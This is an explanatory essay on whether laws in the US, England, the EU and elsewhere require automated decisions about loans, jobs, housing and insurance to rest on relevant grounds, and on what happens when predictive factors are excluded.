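No US federal law gives rejected job applicants or tenants a general right to know the specific reasons for the decision. Colorado tried to fill this gap in 2024 with an AI law that would have entitled people to the principal reasons for automated decisions about jobs, housing, loans and other important matters. The law never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement on May 14, 2026. At the time, the AI company xAI had a legal challenge pending that could delay the new law too.

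The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, if an automated system's output materially influences them. After an adverse outcome, a firm has 30 days to describe, in plain language, the decision and the system's role in it. The firm must also tell the person how to request more information, including the system's name and the types and sources of personal data the system used. Unlike the 2024 law, the statute doesn't expressly require the firm to give its principal reasons. As the statute is worded, our lender might comply by saying that it used a scoring model and, on request, that one type of data was "vehicle information".

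The state's proposed rules would again require firms to give the principal reasons. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), requires these reasons to be specific, so citing "internal standards or policies" isn't enough. If a reason rests on an inference about the person, the firm must disclose the inference and the data behind it. One example is an employer that rejects a job applicant because of the socioeconomic status it inferred from their employment history and where they live. If a reason rests on a score, the firm must also disclose the score, such as 82 out of 100 for the likelihood that a tenant will damage property.

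This could be an improvement for our applicant. If the lender's model used the car to estimate their wealth, the lender would have to say so in the letter, and the applicant could reply with a bank statement. The lender would also have to tell them about the 9%. But the draft is less strict elsewhere. It accepts "health condition information" as specific enough, which wouldn't tell someone with three conditions which of them mattered.

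The draft would also restrict which systems firms can use. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, an analysis by a law firm that advises employers, warns that employers in Colorado won't be able to use a tool for employment decisions if its vendor can't supply the principal reasons for an individual result. The CFPB took roughly the same position on lenders in 2022.

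Businesses have resisted Colorado's rules. The state issued a revised draft on October 6, and in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) replied for the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions still went beyond the statute. The Chamber wanted businesses to have at least a year to comply after the final rules come out. State officials had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, the attorney general has until January 1, 2027 to adopt final rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the law's disclosure duties, and applicants can't sue under it.

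California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two states. California's rules cover only larger businesses and those that deal heavily in personal data, and only systems that substantially replace human decision-making. A firm can therefore avoid them by having a trained employee review each result and giving that employee the power to change it. Where the rules apply, people can find out how the system processed their information and what output it gave. Businesses must generally also offer a way to opt out of the automated decision or an appeal to a person who can overturn it.

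Colorado also lets people correct the data behind a decision and, as far as this is "commercially reasonable", have a human reconsider it. Our applicant could correct the age of the car if the lender had got it wrong, but not the 9%, since the law exempts predictions and scores from correction. They could then ask for a review by someone who must consider the relevant evidence, must not simply defer to the model and must have the authority to approve the loan. But the law doesn't specify whether the age of a car is a good reason to refuse a loan.

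## Does any law require the grounds themselves to be relevant?

A public authority can lose in court because it decided on an irrelevant ground, even if it named that ground honestly. Private firms face this risk much less often. Some laws limit the grounds that health insurers, employers, lenders and car insurers may use, but most of these laws apply a narrower test than moral relevance.

### The teacher with red hair

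English courts can overturn a public body's decision if the body considered something it should have ignored. The classic statement of this rule is in the Court of Appeal's decision in *Associated Provincial Picture Houses Ltd v Wednesbury Corporation* (1947). Parliament had let councils license cinemas to open on Sundays, on whatever conditions they thought fit. Wednesbury's council banned children under 15 from Sunday showings, even with an adult, and a cinema's owners sued.

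Lord Greene, who gave the main judgment, thought a court should check whether the council had considered matters it ought to ignore, or ignored matters it ought to consider. Even if it had done neither, the court could intervene when no reasonable authority could have reached the same decision. The owners lost. Children's health and morals were plainly relevant to the licence, and the council could decide how much they should count.

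Greene's example of a bad ground is a teacher dismissed for having red hair. He took it from a judge in the earlier case of Ethel Short, a teacher whose council had dismissed her because she was married. Officials had looked into the couple's finances and thought she should make way for an unmarried teacher if her husband could support her, according to a news report from the time in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers. Short called this "an alien and irrelevant reason", and the first judge ruled in her favour. The Court of Appeal unanimously disagreed, and councils could keep barring married women from teaching until 1944, as Women's Legal Landmarks' *Short v Poole Corporation (1926)* recounts.

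So the rule that would have protected a red-haired teacher didn't protect the woman who brought the case, although she thought the council's reason was just as irrelevant. Courts decide what is relevant by reading the Act that gave the authority its power. This is close to Williams's purpose test, except that Parliament chooses the purpose and judges interpret it. Courts give no special weight to what the person affected considers relevant.

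The UK Supreme Court restated the doctrine in a 2020 case about Heathrow airport. The UK Human Rights Blog (2020) lists its three kinds of consideration: those the statute identifies, those it excludes, and those the authority may choose to consider.

Suppose a council used our lender's model to offer emergency loans. The Act probably wouldn't mention cars, so the council could consider a car's age unless the purpose of the Act excluded it. If Parliament meant the loans for people in hardship, the council would find it difficult to defend counting an old car against them. If Parliament also told councils to avoid bad debts, the council could make a decent defence by citing the 9% default rate.

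Someone who suspects that a model used an irrelevant factor has to find out which factors it used. Local Government Lawyer warns that irrelevant factors can enter a system while an authority is commissioning or building it and then affect decisions, so using proxies may be unlawful. Lord Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, argued in a lecture that judicial review is in some ways not yet suited to examining automated decisions.

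Chinese law deals with this difficulty more directly, at least according to *Case 2 Unjustified Denial of a Licence* (2026), in which an algorithm refuses an imaginary applicant a licence for a newspaper kiosk. The local authority would have to explain whether the law called for the variables in its algorithm and whether any of them were irrelevant. A court could then review the explanation.

### Arbitrary and capricious

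US courts can set aside a federal agency's action if it is "arbitrary and capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court said that an action is arbitrary and capricious if the agency "relied on factors which Congress has not intended it to consider". The same is true if the agency ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence or reaches a conclusion too implausible to be a matter of expert judgement. The agency in that case had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because manufacturers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach. It lost because it had not considered requiring airbags alone.

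*Judulang v. Holder* (2011) is closer to our applicant's complaint. Joel Judulang had lived in the US since he was a child and faced deportation after a manslaughter conviction. Officials could let some people in this position stay, but the immigration appeals board would consider them only if the legal category that made them deportable matched one on a separate list of grounds for keeping people out of the country. A match depended on how Congress had happened to word the two lists. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the policy, which it compared to flipping a coin, because a match was "irrelevant to the alien's fitness to reside in this country".

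The match had no apparent connection with how anyone would behave, so the ruling doesn't settle what a court should do about a strange factor that predicts well. An agency that used the age of a person's car could at least reply that the car's age was evidence of whether the person would default.

Several recent cases about automated decisions have depended on issues other than relevance. In April 2025, the US government ended more than 1,400 humanities grants. According to court findings described by SDNY Blog, officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had relied heavily on ChatGPT to write reasons for connecting grants with diversity, equity and inclusion. The grantees argued, among other things, that ending grants en masse without considering them individually was arbitrary and capricious, according to an opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District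 of New York (2026).

The judge ruled for the grantees in May 2026. CBS News reports that she found that ending the grants violated the First Amendment and equal protection, and that DOGE had no statutory authority to do it. She objected partly to the ground itself, because she found that the government had discriminated against certain viewpoints. The Constitution has no similar rule against basing a decision on a person's old car.

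An Austrian court ruled in September 2025 that the public employment service's algorithm for assessing jobseekers complied with the GDPR's limits on automated decisions. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* explains that advisers kept real authority and could override the algorithm. An early version of the model had scored women lower for being women, but this legal question was whether the advisers or the algorithm made the decision.

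New Zealand's Court of Appeal considered an automated system that had produced inaccurate criminal histories. A lawyer quoted in NBR's *Appeal Court ruling a warning to Govt on AI use, lawyer says* thinks the ruling means people can challenge government decisions made with AI. The complaint was about accuracy, so it would not cover a decision based on a correct record of someone's old car.

### This patient's circumstances

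Some health insurance laws list the grounds a private company may use. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies when an insurer uses AI to help judge whether care is medically necessary. The tool must rely on the patient's medical history, their circumstances as their doctor presents them, and other relevant information in their clinical records. It may not rely solely on data about a group. Only a doctor or another qualified professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary.

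Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for older and disabled Americans, have followed a similar federal rule since 2024. They must consider the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. The agency in charge of Medicare told insurers that they could use an algorithm to predict how long someone would need nursing care, but couldn't end coverage because of the prediction alone. They had to check the patient's condition first.

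These rules come close to requiring morally relevant grounds. They fit Williams's view that ill health is the proper ground for medical care, and they would probably exclude factors like a patient's credit score even if it predicted recovery. But the ban on relying "solely" on group data is weaker than it may appear. A tool could use a patient's age, diagnosis and mobility to find similar patients and report how long they needed care. It would be using facts about this patient, but as Schauer's argument suggests, its estimate would still depend on what happened to other people.

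nH Predict reportedly works in roughly this way. It estimates how long people will need care after a hospital stay by comparing them with a database of about six million patients. Patients and their families are suing UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, alleging that it used these estimates to override doctors and stop paying for care. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide.

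The lawsuit also alleges a 90% error rate, because about nine in ten of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed. But it puts the share of patients who appeal at only about 0.2%. Out of 10,000 refusals, this would mean:

Appeals: 10,000 × 0.2% = 20

Reversals: 20 × 90% = 18

The other 9,980 patients may have had weaker cases, or may have been too ill to appeal. The reversals are worrying, but we can't infer from them how often the tool was wrong overall.

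In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The judge let the contract claims continue because the insurer's documents had promised that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. If the patients win on those claims, it will be because the insurer broke a promise about who would decide, not because it relied on irrelevant facts.

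Other states have since passed similar laws, some of which also focus on who decides:

| State | In force since | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | September 2025 | An automated system may not refuse care, wholly or partly |
| Maryland | October 2025 | Grounds much like California's, and no sole reliance on group data |
| Nebraska | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a refusal |
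| Arizona | Mid-2026 | A medical director must review each refusal |

A doctor who reviews a refusal may notice an irrelevant ground, but of the laws in the table, only Maryland's lists the proper grounds. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to employers' self-funded plans, which cover most US workers who get insurance through their jobs.

### When a factor harms a protected group

For employers and lenders, US law has tested relevance mainly through disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a North Carolina power company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests for its better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men. Employees who got these jobs before the requirements existed did them well without a diploma. The Supreme Court held that if a requirement shuts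 out black workers, the employer must show that it is related to the job, whatever the employer intended.

A white worker without a diploma faced the same pointless requirement but couldn't make this argument, because the requirement didn't disproportionately exclude white people. Under the disparate-impact doctrine, courts consider a factor's relevance only after somebody has shown that it disproportionately harms a protected group.

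Even then, "job-related" can mean little more than statistically relevant. An employer can often defend a test by showing that people with higher scores do better work, though the evidence has to be sound. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Court rejected a study that compared workers' scores with their supervisors' vague opinions of them.

Regulation B included a version of this test for almost fifty years. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) quotes the old commentary, under which a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be illegal unless it met "a legitimate business need that cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less harmful means.

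Suppose, unlike in our original example, that black applicants were twice as likely as white applicants to drive old cars. The lender could argue that it needed to avoid defaults. But if asking about savings predicted default just as well and disadvantaged black applicants less, the lender would have to ask about savings instead. If every group drove equally old cars, a lender with the same model would have nothing to justify, and the applicants it refused would have no claim.

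The CFPB removed this test from Regulation B in a rule it published on April 22, 2026, which took effect on July 21. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the credit statute prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits but does not mention the effects of a lender's practices. The agency also feared that the test would lead lenders to consider race when designing their policies in order to avoid liability, or discourage them from trying cheaper and more innovative methods.

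The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Opponents pointed out that the congressional reports behind the statute referred to *Griggs*. The agency accepted this as evidence of what Congress intended, but gave more weight to the statute's text. NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, replies that the Supreme Court interpreted similar words in *Griggs* itself.

Under the new rule, a neutral factor violates Regulation B only if it is a proxy for a protected trait and the lender designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of that trait. Regulation B no longer requires a lender to have a business reason for keeping its car rule, even if the lender notices that the rule mainly disadvantages one group. The regulation still lets lenders consider "any information obtained" unless they use it to discriminate or another provision forbids it.

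Two lawsuits seek to undo the changes. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others filed the first in Washington on May 27, 2026. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, and written arguments will run until January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed the second in Massachusetts on October 29, according to their lawyers' announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The first lawsuit argues that the rule is arbitrary and capricious, so the court may have to apply *State Farm* to the agency that removed the relevance test for lenders.

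Some disparate-impact claims will survive however those cases are decided. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991, and the Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages. Several states also have their own rules for credit. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this on the day the CFPB published its rule, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) reports. Borrowers can also argue that the CFPB has misread the statute, since courts don't have to defer to its interpretation. No federal appeals court has definitively ruled out disparate-impact claims under the statute, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

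### An old applicant and an old car

Regulation B has a separate standard for scoring systems, which may look like a general test of relevance. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2022) contains the Federal Reserve's parallel version. A system counts as "demonstrably and statistically sound" if it meets four conditions:

- Its data come from comparing creditworthy applicants with others who applied within a reasonable recent period.
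- Its developers built it to evaluate creditworthiness in line with the lender's legitimate business interests.
- They developed and validated it with accepted statistical methods.
- The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it to keep it predictive.

Our lender's model could meet all four. A model that used sneaker colour could too, if colour went on predicting default.

But the CFPB's commentary (2014) explains that a lender has to meet these conditions only if its system scores the *applicant's* age. A system that meets them still can't count age against anyone who is 62 or older. A lender without such a system may consider age only to determine a "pertinent element of creditworthiness", which means information with a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness. This is the closest Regulation B comes to requiring relevance, and it protects people from misuse of their own age.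 A lender that ignores applicants' ages doesn't have to meet this standard to consider the age of their cars.

### What an insurer has to show

US insurers usually have to justify their prices with data. State laws typically forbid rates that are excessive, inadequate or "unfairly discriminatory", which mostly means charging people different prices when their expected costs are the same. If drivers with low credit scores cost 20% more to insure, charging them 20% more is fair in this sense, and charging everyone the same may not be.

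This standard requires more evidence than Regulation B does, but the evidence is about statistical relevance. The US actuarial profession's standard on classifying risks doesn't require an actuary to show that a factor causes losses. An actuary with good data could therefore defend a factor that most customers would find absurd.

Some states add restrictions because they don't think prediction is enough. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts don't let car insurers use credit scores to set prices. Other states allow the scores but require insurers to make exceptions for misfortunes such as serious illness, following the debates that Kiviat studied.

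California also ranks the permitted factors. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, a driver's safety record must matter most to the price of car insurance, followed by the miles they drive each year and then their years of driving experience. The insurance commissioner can allow other factors that have a substantial relationship to the risk of loss, but they have to matter less. An insurer can't let a driver's postcode outweigh their safety record just because its model predicts better that way. In 2019 the state stopped insurers from using sex as a factor.

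This duty is stronger than a list of banned traits because it limits how much a permitted factor can count. It comes close to the narrower duty that covers only principal factors. Voters chose the ranking, which gives it some democratic authority, although the majority could have chosen badly.

New York instead tries to test the link between factor and outcome. Under 2024 guidance from the state's financial regulator, insurers that use AI or unconventional consumer data should be able to show a clear, statistically significant and rational relationship between each variable and the relevant risk. "Rational" seems to require an explanation as well as a correlation. An insurer could probably explain why an old car with worn brakes leads to more accidents, but would find it harder to explain why its owner's taste in music does. The guidance doesn't specify how good the explanation must be, so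 a story about responsibility, like the one insurers told about credit scores, might be enough.

### A right to reasonable inferences

*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), by the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, proposes a broader duty for private firms. It argues that European data protection law gives people considerable control over the data they provide but much less over what firms infer from it. Someone can correct the recorded age of their car, for instance, but may have no effective way to dispute the conclusion that they are a bad risk.

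Their proposal covers "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy or damage reputations, or which are hard to verify and affect important decisions. Before using one, a firm would have to explain:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference,
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

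People could then challenge an inference they thought unreasonable.

The car-age lender could easily meet the third requirement, since we assumed its estimates are accurate. It could meet the second fairly easily too, because a lender may care about the risk of default. Most of the dispute would be about the first. The lender would have to explain why it may use someone's car to judge whether they will repay, and answering that old cars predict default would only repeat its case for the third requirement.

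Critics can object that "acceptable" is too vague for a firm to follow. A lender can test whether a factor predicts default, but it can't test whether a regulator will consider the factor acceptable. Courts and regulators would still have to settle disagreements about relevance case by case. That would be slow, though English judges have done much the same with public bodies since before *Wednesbury*.

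Firms also worry about trade secrets. A lender that must publish its reasons for using each inference may reveal its most valuable discoveries to competitors. The lender could show those reasons to a regulator in confidence, as insurers already do with some of their pricing methods, but then applicants would have to trust the regulator. Justifying every inference in a model with hundreds of factors would also be expensive, especially for small lenders. Large lenders might just produce standard paragraphs that few people would read.

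Another objection is that Europe may not need a new right. The GDPR already places private companies under a general duty to use personal data that are "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purposes. But this ties relevance to the company's own purpose, so a lender can argue that any good predictor of default is relevant. An applicant could reply that information about the car isn't *necessary* if asking about savings would work as well.

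Under the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, a lender must assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. It can't use information from social networks, or sensitive data such as health records. Sneaker colour would almost certainly fail the relevance test. A car is an asset, so its age might pass, particularly if the lender could explain what it showed about the applicant's finances.

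English contract law has a partial counterpart in *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015). An engineer had disappeared from a ship, and his employer decided that he had killed himself and refused to pay his widow a death benefit. The UK Supreme Court ruled for her by three to two, and held that a party making such a decision under a contract should consider the relevant matters and exclude irrelevant ones. This could help a borrower whose bank makes a discretionary decision about an existing account, but it wouldn't normally help a new applicant, who has no contract with the bank yet.

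Public bodies in England and US federal agencies therefore have a general duty to use relevant grounds, while private firms' duties mostly depend on the industry and the place. Europe comes closest to a general rule for private firms, though a lender there can still argue that a ground is relevant simply because it is predictive. In the US, our applicant can find out that the lender refused them because of their car, but has no general right to sue the lender for relying on a poor reason.

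## Who gains and who loses when a predictive factor is excluded?

If a court ordered lenders to stop considering what car an applicant drives, some applicants with old cars would get loans they can't get now. Others might pay more for their loans or be turned down.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender and are alike in everything it knows except their cars. Half have old cars, and 12% of this half would default. The other half have newer cars, and 6% of them would default. A lender that may not consider the car has to treat all 1,000 as one group:

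(500 × 12% + 500 × 6%) / 1,000 = 9%

The effect of excluding the age of applicants' cars depends on the lender's margins. One lender makes $200 on each loan that is repaid and loses $1,800 on each default, so it breaks even when 10% of borrowers default. Another makes $160 and loses $1,840, so it breaks even at 8%. When both lenders know the cars' ages, they approve people with newer cars and refuse the rest. Without that information, the first lender approves everyone and the second approves nobody.

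| | Car age used (either lender) | Car age excluded, break-even 10% | Car age excluded, break-even 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans made | 500 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Borrowers who repay | 470 | 910 | 0 |
| Borrowers who default | 30 | 90 | 0 |
| Good borrowers refused | 440 | 0 | 910 |
| Lender's profit | $40,000 (first) or $20,000 (second) | $20,000 | $0 |

At the first lender, 440 people with old cars get loans and repay them. Another 60 default, and some of them would have been better off without a loan. At the second lender, 470 people with newer cars lose loans they would have repaid, and nobody with an old car gains.

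The second lender would probably raise its prices before it gave up. If a default still costs $1,840, the lender has to make about $182 on each good loan to break even at a 9% default rate. But some people with newer cars may decide the loan is no longer worth it. If 200 of them leave, the default rate among the remaining 800 rises to 9.75%, and the lender needs about $199 on each good loan. That increase may drive away more of the safer borrowers. Economists call this *adverse selection*, and it can shrink a market a great deal.

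### What a typing mistake predicts

These costs arise only if the excluded factor predicts something, and some very strange factors do. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Rise of FinTechs* that the traces people leave by visiting a website predict default about as well as a credit bureau's score.

Their data came from a German online furniture shop that sends goods first and asks for payment afterwards, so each of its 270,399 purchases was in effect a small loan. The shop recorded ten facts about each order, including the customer's device, email provider and time of purchase. A customer counted as defaulting if the shop passed the debt to a collection agency, which happened about three and a half months after the order on average. Berg and colleagues report these default rates for customers who had a credit score:

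| Customers | Default rate |
|---|---|
| All | 0.94% |
| Email from T-Online, a premium provider | 0.51% |
| Ordered from an Apple iOS device | 1.07% |
| Ordered from an Android device | 1.79% |
| Email from Yahoo | 1.96% |
| Ordered at night | 1.97% |
| Made a typing mistake in their email address | 5.09% |

A model can be judged by how often it rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who paid. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time. The credit score alone did so 68.3% of the time, the ten facts alone 69.6%, and the two together 73.6%.

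Berg and colleagues think that the device partly reveals income and that the time of day reveals something about self-control. People who shop at night because they work until midnight would probably object to the second inference. Even so, the furniture shop would lose useful information if it had to ignore these facts. The loss might matter most for customers with too little credit history to have a score, since the ten facts predicted their defaults at least as well as those of customers with scores, and the shop had less other information about them.

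However, about 95% of the customers who mistyped their email address paid, so a factor can improve a model's predictions even when nearly everyone it counts against would pay.

### When Chile deleted its default records

In February 2012, Chile passed a law that forced credit bureaus to stop reporting the defaults of anyone who owed less than about $5,000 in total. The law covered 2.8 million people, or 21% of adults. Banks could still see whether someone had defaulted on a bank loan, but no longer whether they had failed to pay a department store or bounced a cheque.

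Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, trained one model to predict default with the deleted records and another without them. Comparing the models' predictions showed which people would look safer to a bank after the deletion and which would look riskier. They then compared changes in these people's borrowing with changes among people whose predicted risk stayed the same.

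Borrowing rose by 11.8% among people who now looked safer and fell by 6.4% among those who looked riskier. The second group was larger, so combined borrowing fell by 3.5%. Those whose predicted risk rose most tended to be poorer people who didn't own homes and had never defaulted. Banks could no longer distinguish them from people who had defaulted, which put them in the same position as the newer-car owners in the example.

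Most people accept missed payments as relevant to a loan, so Chile's law excluded a much better ground than the age of a car. Excluding a weaker predictor would presumably do less harm. But the study indicates that the people likely to suffer are those who resemble the intended beneficiaries in everything the lender can still see.

### Home insurance without credit scores

Washington State's insurance commissioner banned insurers from setting prices by credit history from June 2021, arguing that the pandemic had made these histories unreliable. A court overturned the ban that October, but legal disputes over the issue continued until August 2022.

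In *Pricing Protection* (2026), Blonz, Hossain and colleagues used this episode to study home insurance. They followed the same mortgages from one renewal to the next, so fixed differences between houses or owners couldn't explain the results. Relative to premiums for homeowners in the middle fifth of credit scores, the ban lowered premiums for the lowest fifth by about $175 a year and raised them for the highest fifth by about $100. It removed roughly 70% of the price gap between low and high scores, and the gap returned when the ban ended.

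Blonz and colleagues found no sign that people changed how much coverage they bought or fell behind on their mortgages. So this exclusion mostly moved money from people with good credit to people with bad credit. One likely reason people kept their coverage is that mortgage lenders usually require home insurance, so safer customers couldn't drop it when their prices rose. The ban was also brief, and a longer one might have led more people to change their policies.

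Unlike sneaker colour, a credit score may have a sensible connection to home insurance. People with little money to spare may claim for small repairs that others would pay for themselves. That explains why the score predicts claims, but it also means insurers charge people more for being short of money.

### Employers who have to guess

Many US states and cities have stopped employers from asking about criminal records on application forms, a policy called "ban the box". Supporters hoped it would help black men in particular, because they are more likely to have records.

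For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after both places barred employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. They varied whether the applicant had a felony conviction and whether his name was distinctively black or white. Employers who asked about records were 63% more likely to call applicants without one than those with one. But at the companies that had to remove the question, white applicants went from receiving 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants to receiving 43% more.

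Suppose an employer wants to avoid people with criminal records, and 10% of white applicants and 20% of black applicants have one. If the application form asks about records, a black applicant without one can say so. If it doesn't ask, an employer willing to break discrimination law can guess from the applicant's name, and the 20% rate then counts against every black applicant. The harm is greater if the employer wrongly believes the rate is 50%. Agan and Starr think exaggerated beliefs of this kind best explain their results.

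The policy's overall effect on employment is less certain. Doleac and Hansen, in *Does "Ban the Box" Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, estimated that it lowered employment among young, low-skilled black men by 3.4 percentage points. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025) corrected errors in how they had coded the laws. After these corrections, the result held in one of the two surveys they had used, but the other, much larger survey no longer showed a significant effect. Agan and Starr's finding could still be right, because it concerns callbacks, which are only the first stage of hiring.

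Excluding a factor can harm a group even if no employer uses race to guess at the missing information. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, studied bans on checking job applicants' credit reports. The bans lowered the rate at which black job-seekers found work by 3 percentage points, and black recruits became 4 points more likely to lose their new jobs involuntarily. Critics of the checks had argued that checking credit hurt black applicants, who have worse credit on average.

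Their explanation is that other ways of judging applicants, such as interviews, are less reliable for black applicants. The random error in these judgments has a standard deviation about 60% larger than for white applicants. To see why this matters, suppose that interview errors for white applicants vary as much as ability does. An employer who weighs the evidence sensibly should give an interview this much weight:

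White applicants: 1 / (1 + 1²) = 50%

Black applicants: 1 / (1 + 1.6²) ≈ 28%

An equally impressive interview then improves the employer's opinion of a black applicant little more than half as much. A clean credit report could make up some of the difference, but the ban prevents the employer from seeing it. On this account, excluding a factor most hurts the people for whom it was most informative compared with the alternatives, who aren't necessarily the people who scored best on it.

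The bans did help some of the people they were meant to help. *Who Benefits from Bans on Employers' Credit Checks?* (Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison, 2021) found that unemployed people who had recently had trouble paying their bills became about 28% more likely to find work. This is compatible with Bartik and Nelson's result, because many black job-seekers have good credit and many people in financial trouble are white.

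Excluding a factor should do very little harm if it doesn't predict the outcome. According to *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, a bankruptcy on someone's credit report predicts how they will handle credit, but not how they will do at work once basic facts about them are taken into account. When credit bureaus removed these records, people's credit limits rose considerably and their employment and earnings didn't change. An employer therefore has a much weaker case than a lender for considering a bankruptcy, even before anyone asks whether doing so is fair.

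### Rebuilding the car

A lender that drops the car's age from its model may end up with a model that behaves as if it were still there. Suppose that the lenders in the first example can also see applicants' bank transactions. Of the people with old cars, 80% paid a garage last year, compared with 20% of those with newer cars. If garage bills matter only because they go with old cars, the default rates are:

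Paid a garage: (400 × 12% + 100 × 6%) / 500 = 10.8%

Didn't pay a garage: (100 × 12% + 400 × 6%) / 500 = 7.2%

The first lender breaks even at 10%, so it refuses everyone who paid a garage. If it had been allowed to look at their cars, it would still have refused 400 of these people, who have old cars, but it would have lent to the other 100, who have newer ones. Nobody has to plan this, because the training algorithm gives weight to garage bills when they improve its predictions. Several more factors of this kind could together predict a car's age almost perfectly.

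The same clue helps the second lender, which can now approve the people who didn't pay a garage, including 400 of those with newer cars. So good substitutes reduce the losses from an exclusion, but they also make it less effective. A ban is therefore unlikely to be both ruinous and easy for firms to get around.

A model can reconstruct some excluded factors from the remaining data better than others. In the German data, the type of device and its operating system were closely related, so banning one would have achieved little. A score built from all ten facts had a correlation of only about 10% with the credit bureau's score, so a lender couldn't have inferred those facts from the bureau's score.

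Employers seem to have replaced credit reports with other requirements when credit checks were banned. *"No More Credit Score" Employer Credit Check Bans and Signal Substitution*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that they asked for more education and experience after the bans. Employment rose in the neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores, but people with slightly better scores, people under 22 and black workers appear to have done relatively worse. Many applicants would consider a degree more relevant to a job than a credit report, but asking for one puts young people without a degree at a disadvantage, even if they have no debts.

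Washington's insurers did not manage to reconstruct credit scores from other data in the few months they had. In California, Massachusetts and Maryland, which have banned credit-based pricing of home insurance for years, the price gap between homeowners with low and high scores is about 56% smaller than in other states, a smaller difference than Washington's 70%. Insurers in those three states may have had time to find substitutes for credit scores, or the states may differ in other ways.

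The Consumer Federation of America (2023) wants more states to ban credit scores in car insurance, and thinks a ban must come with tests that check whether other factors preserve the same disparities. To test whether other factors in a model stand in for car age after it is excluded, someone has to keep recording the age of people's cars.

### Using only what people accept

A lender or court could try to avoid all this by starting with the factors that people consider fair. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, measured how much this would reduce accuracy. They asked 200 Mechanical Turk workers which of nine facts about Florida defendants were fair to use for predicting reoffending. They trained a model on each of the 512 possible combinations of these facts and scored each model's fairness by the share of workers who considered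 every fact in it fair to use.

A high score is hard to reach because each added factor gives people another chance to object. If 90% of people accept each of ten factors and their objections are unrelated, only about 35% (0.9¹⁰) accept all ten.

The number of previous offences, which most workers accepted, gave a large gain in accuracy. Adding other widely accepted factors, such as the current charge, helped only slightly. The next large gain came from the defendant's age, which predicts reoffending well but which most workers thought unfair to use. The best model included age only when the researchers allowed up to 55% of workers to object to something in the model. Further factors added very little.

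The researchers found a similar trade-off in New York police data on who was carrying an illegal weapon, and concluded that some loss of accuracy was unavoidable in both cases. But the models that more people accepted also had more equal error rates between white and non-white people. They attribute this to the accepted factors being only weakly correlated with race, and warn that it won't be true everywhere.

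*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that reducing the influence of unfair factors lowers performance only slightly. But it identifies those factors by analysing how the model reaches its decisions rather than by asking people which factors they accept, so the two results don't really conflict.

### What is worth paying for

A duty can be worth keeping even if it has serious drawbacks. Courts exclude some reliable evidence because the police obtained it illegally, and few people would bring back race as a factor in lending if it turned out to make loans cheaper. Someone can accept every number in this section and still think that the car's age is an improper ground and that the lender should ignore it.

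The overall cost may also be small. US credit bureaus must remove a bankruptcy from a person's report after seven or ten years, depending on its type. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* estimates that this is worth about $19 million a year to people who were once bankrupt, and that it reduces total welfare by about $598,000, or 3 cents for each dollar they gain. According to the researchers' post for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, the gain comes from borrowers who have never been bankrupt, and who now pay more because lenders can't tell the two groups apart. Those borrowers lose roughly $19.6 million in total.

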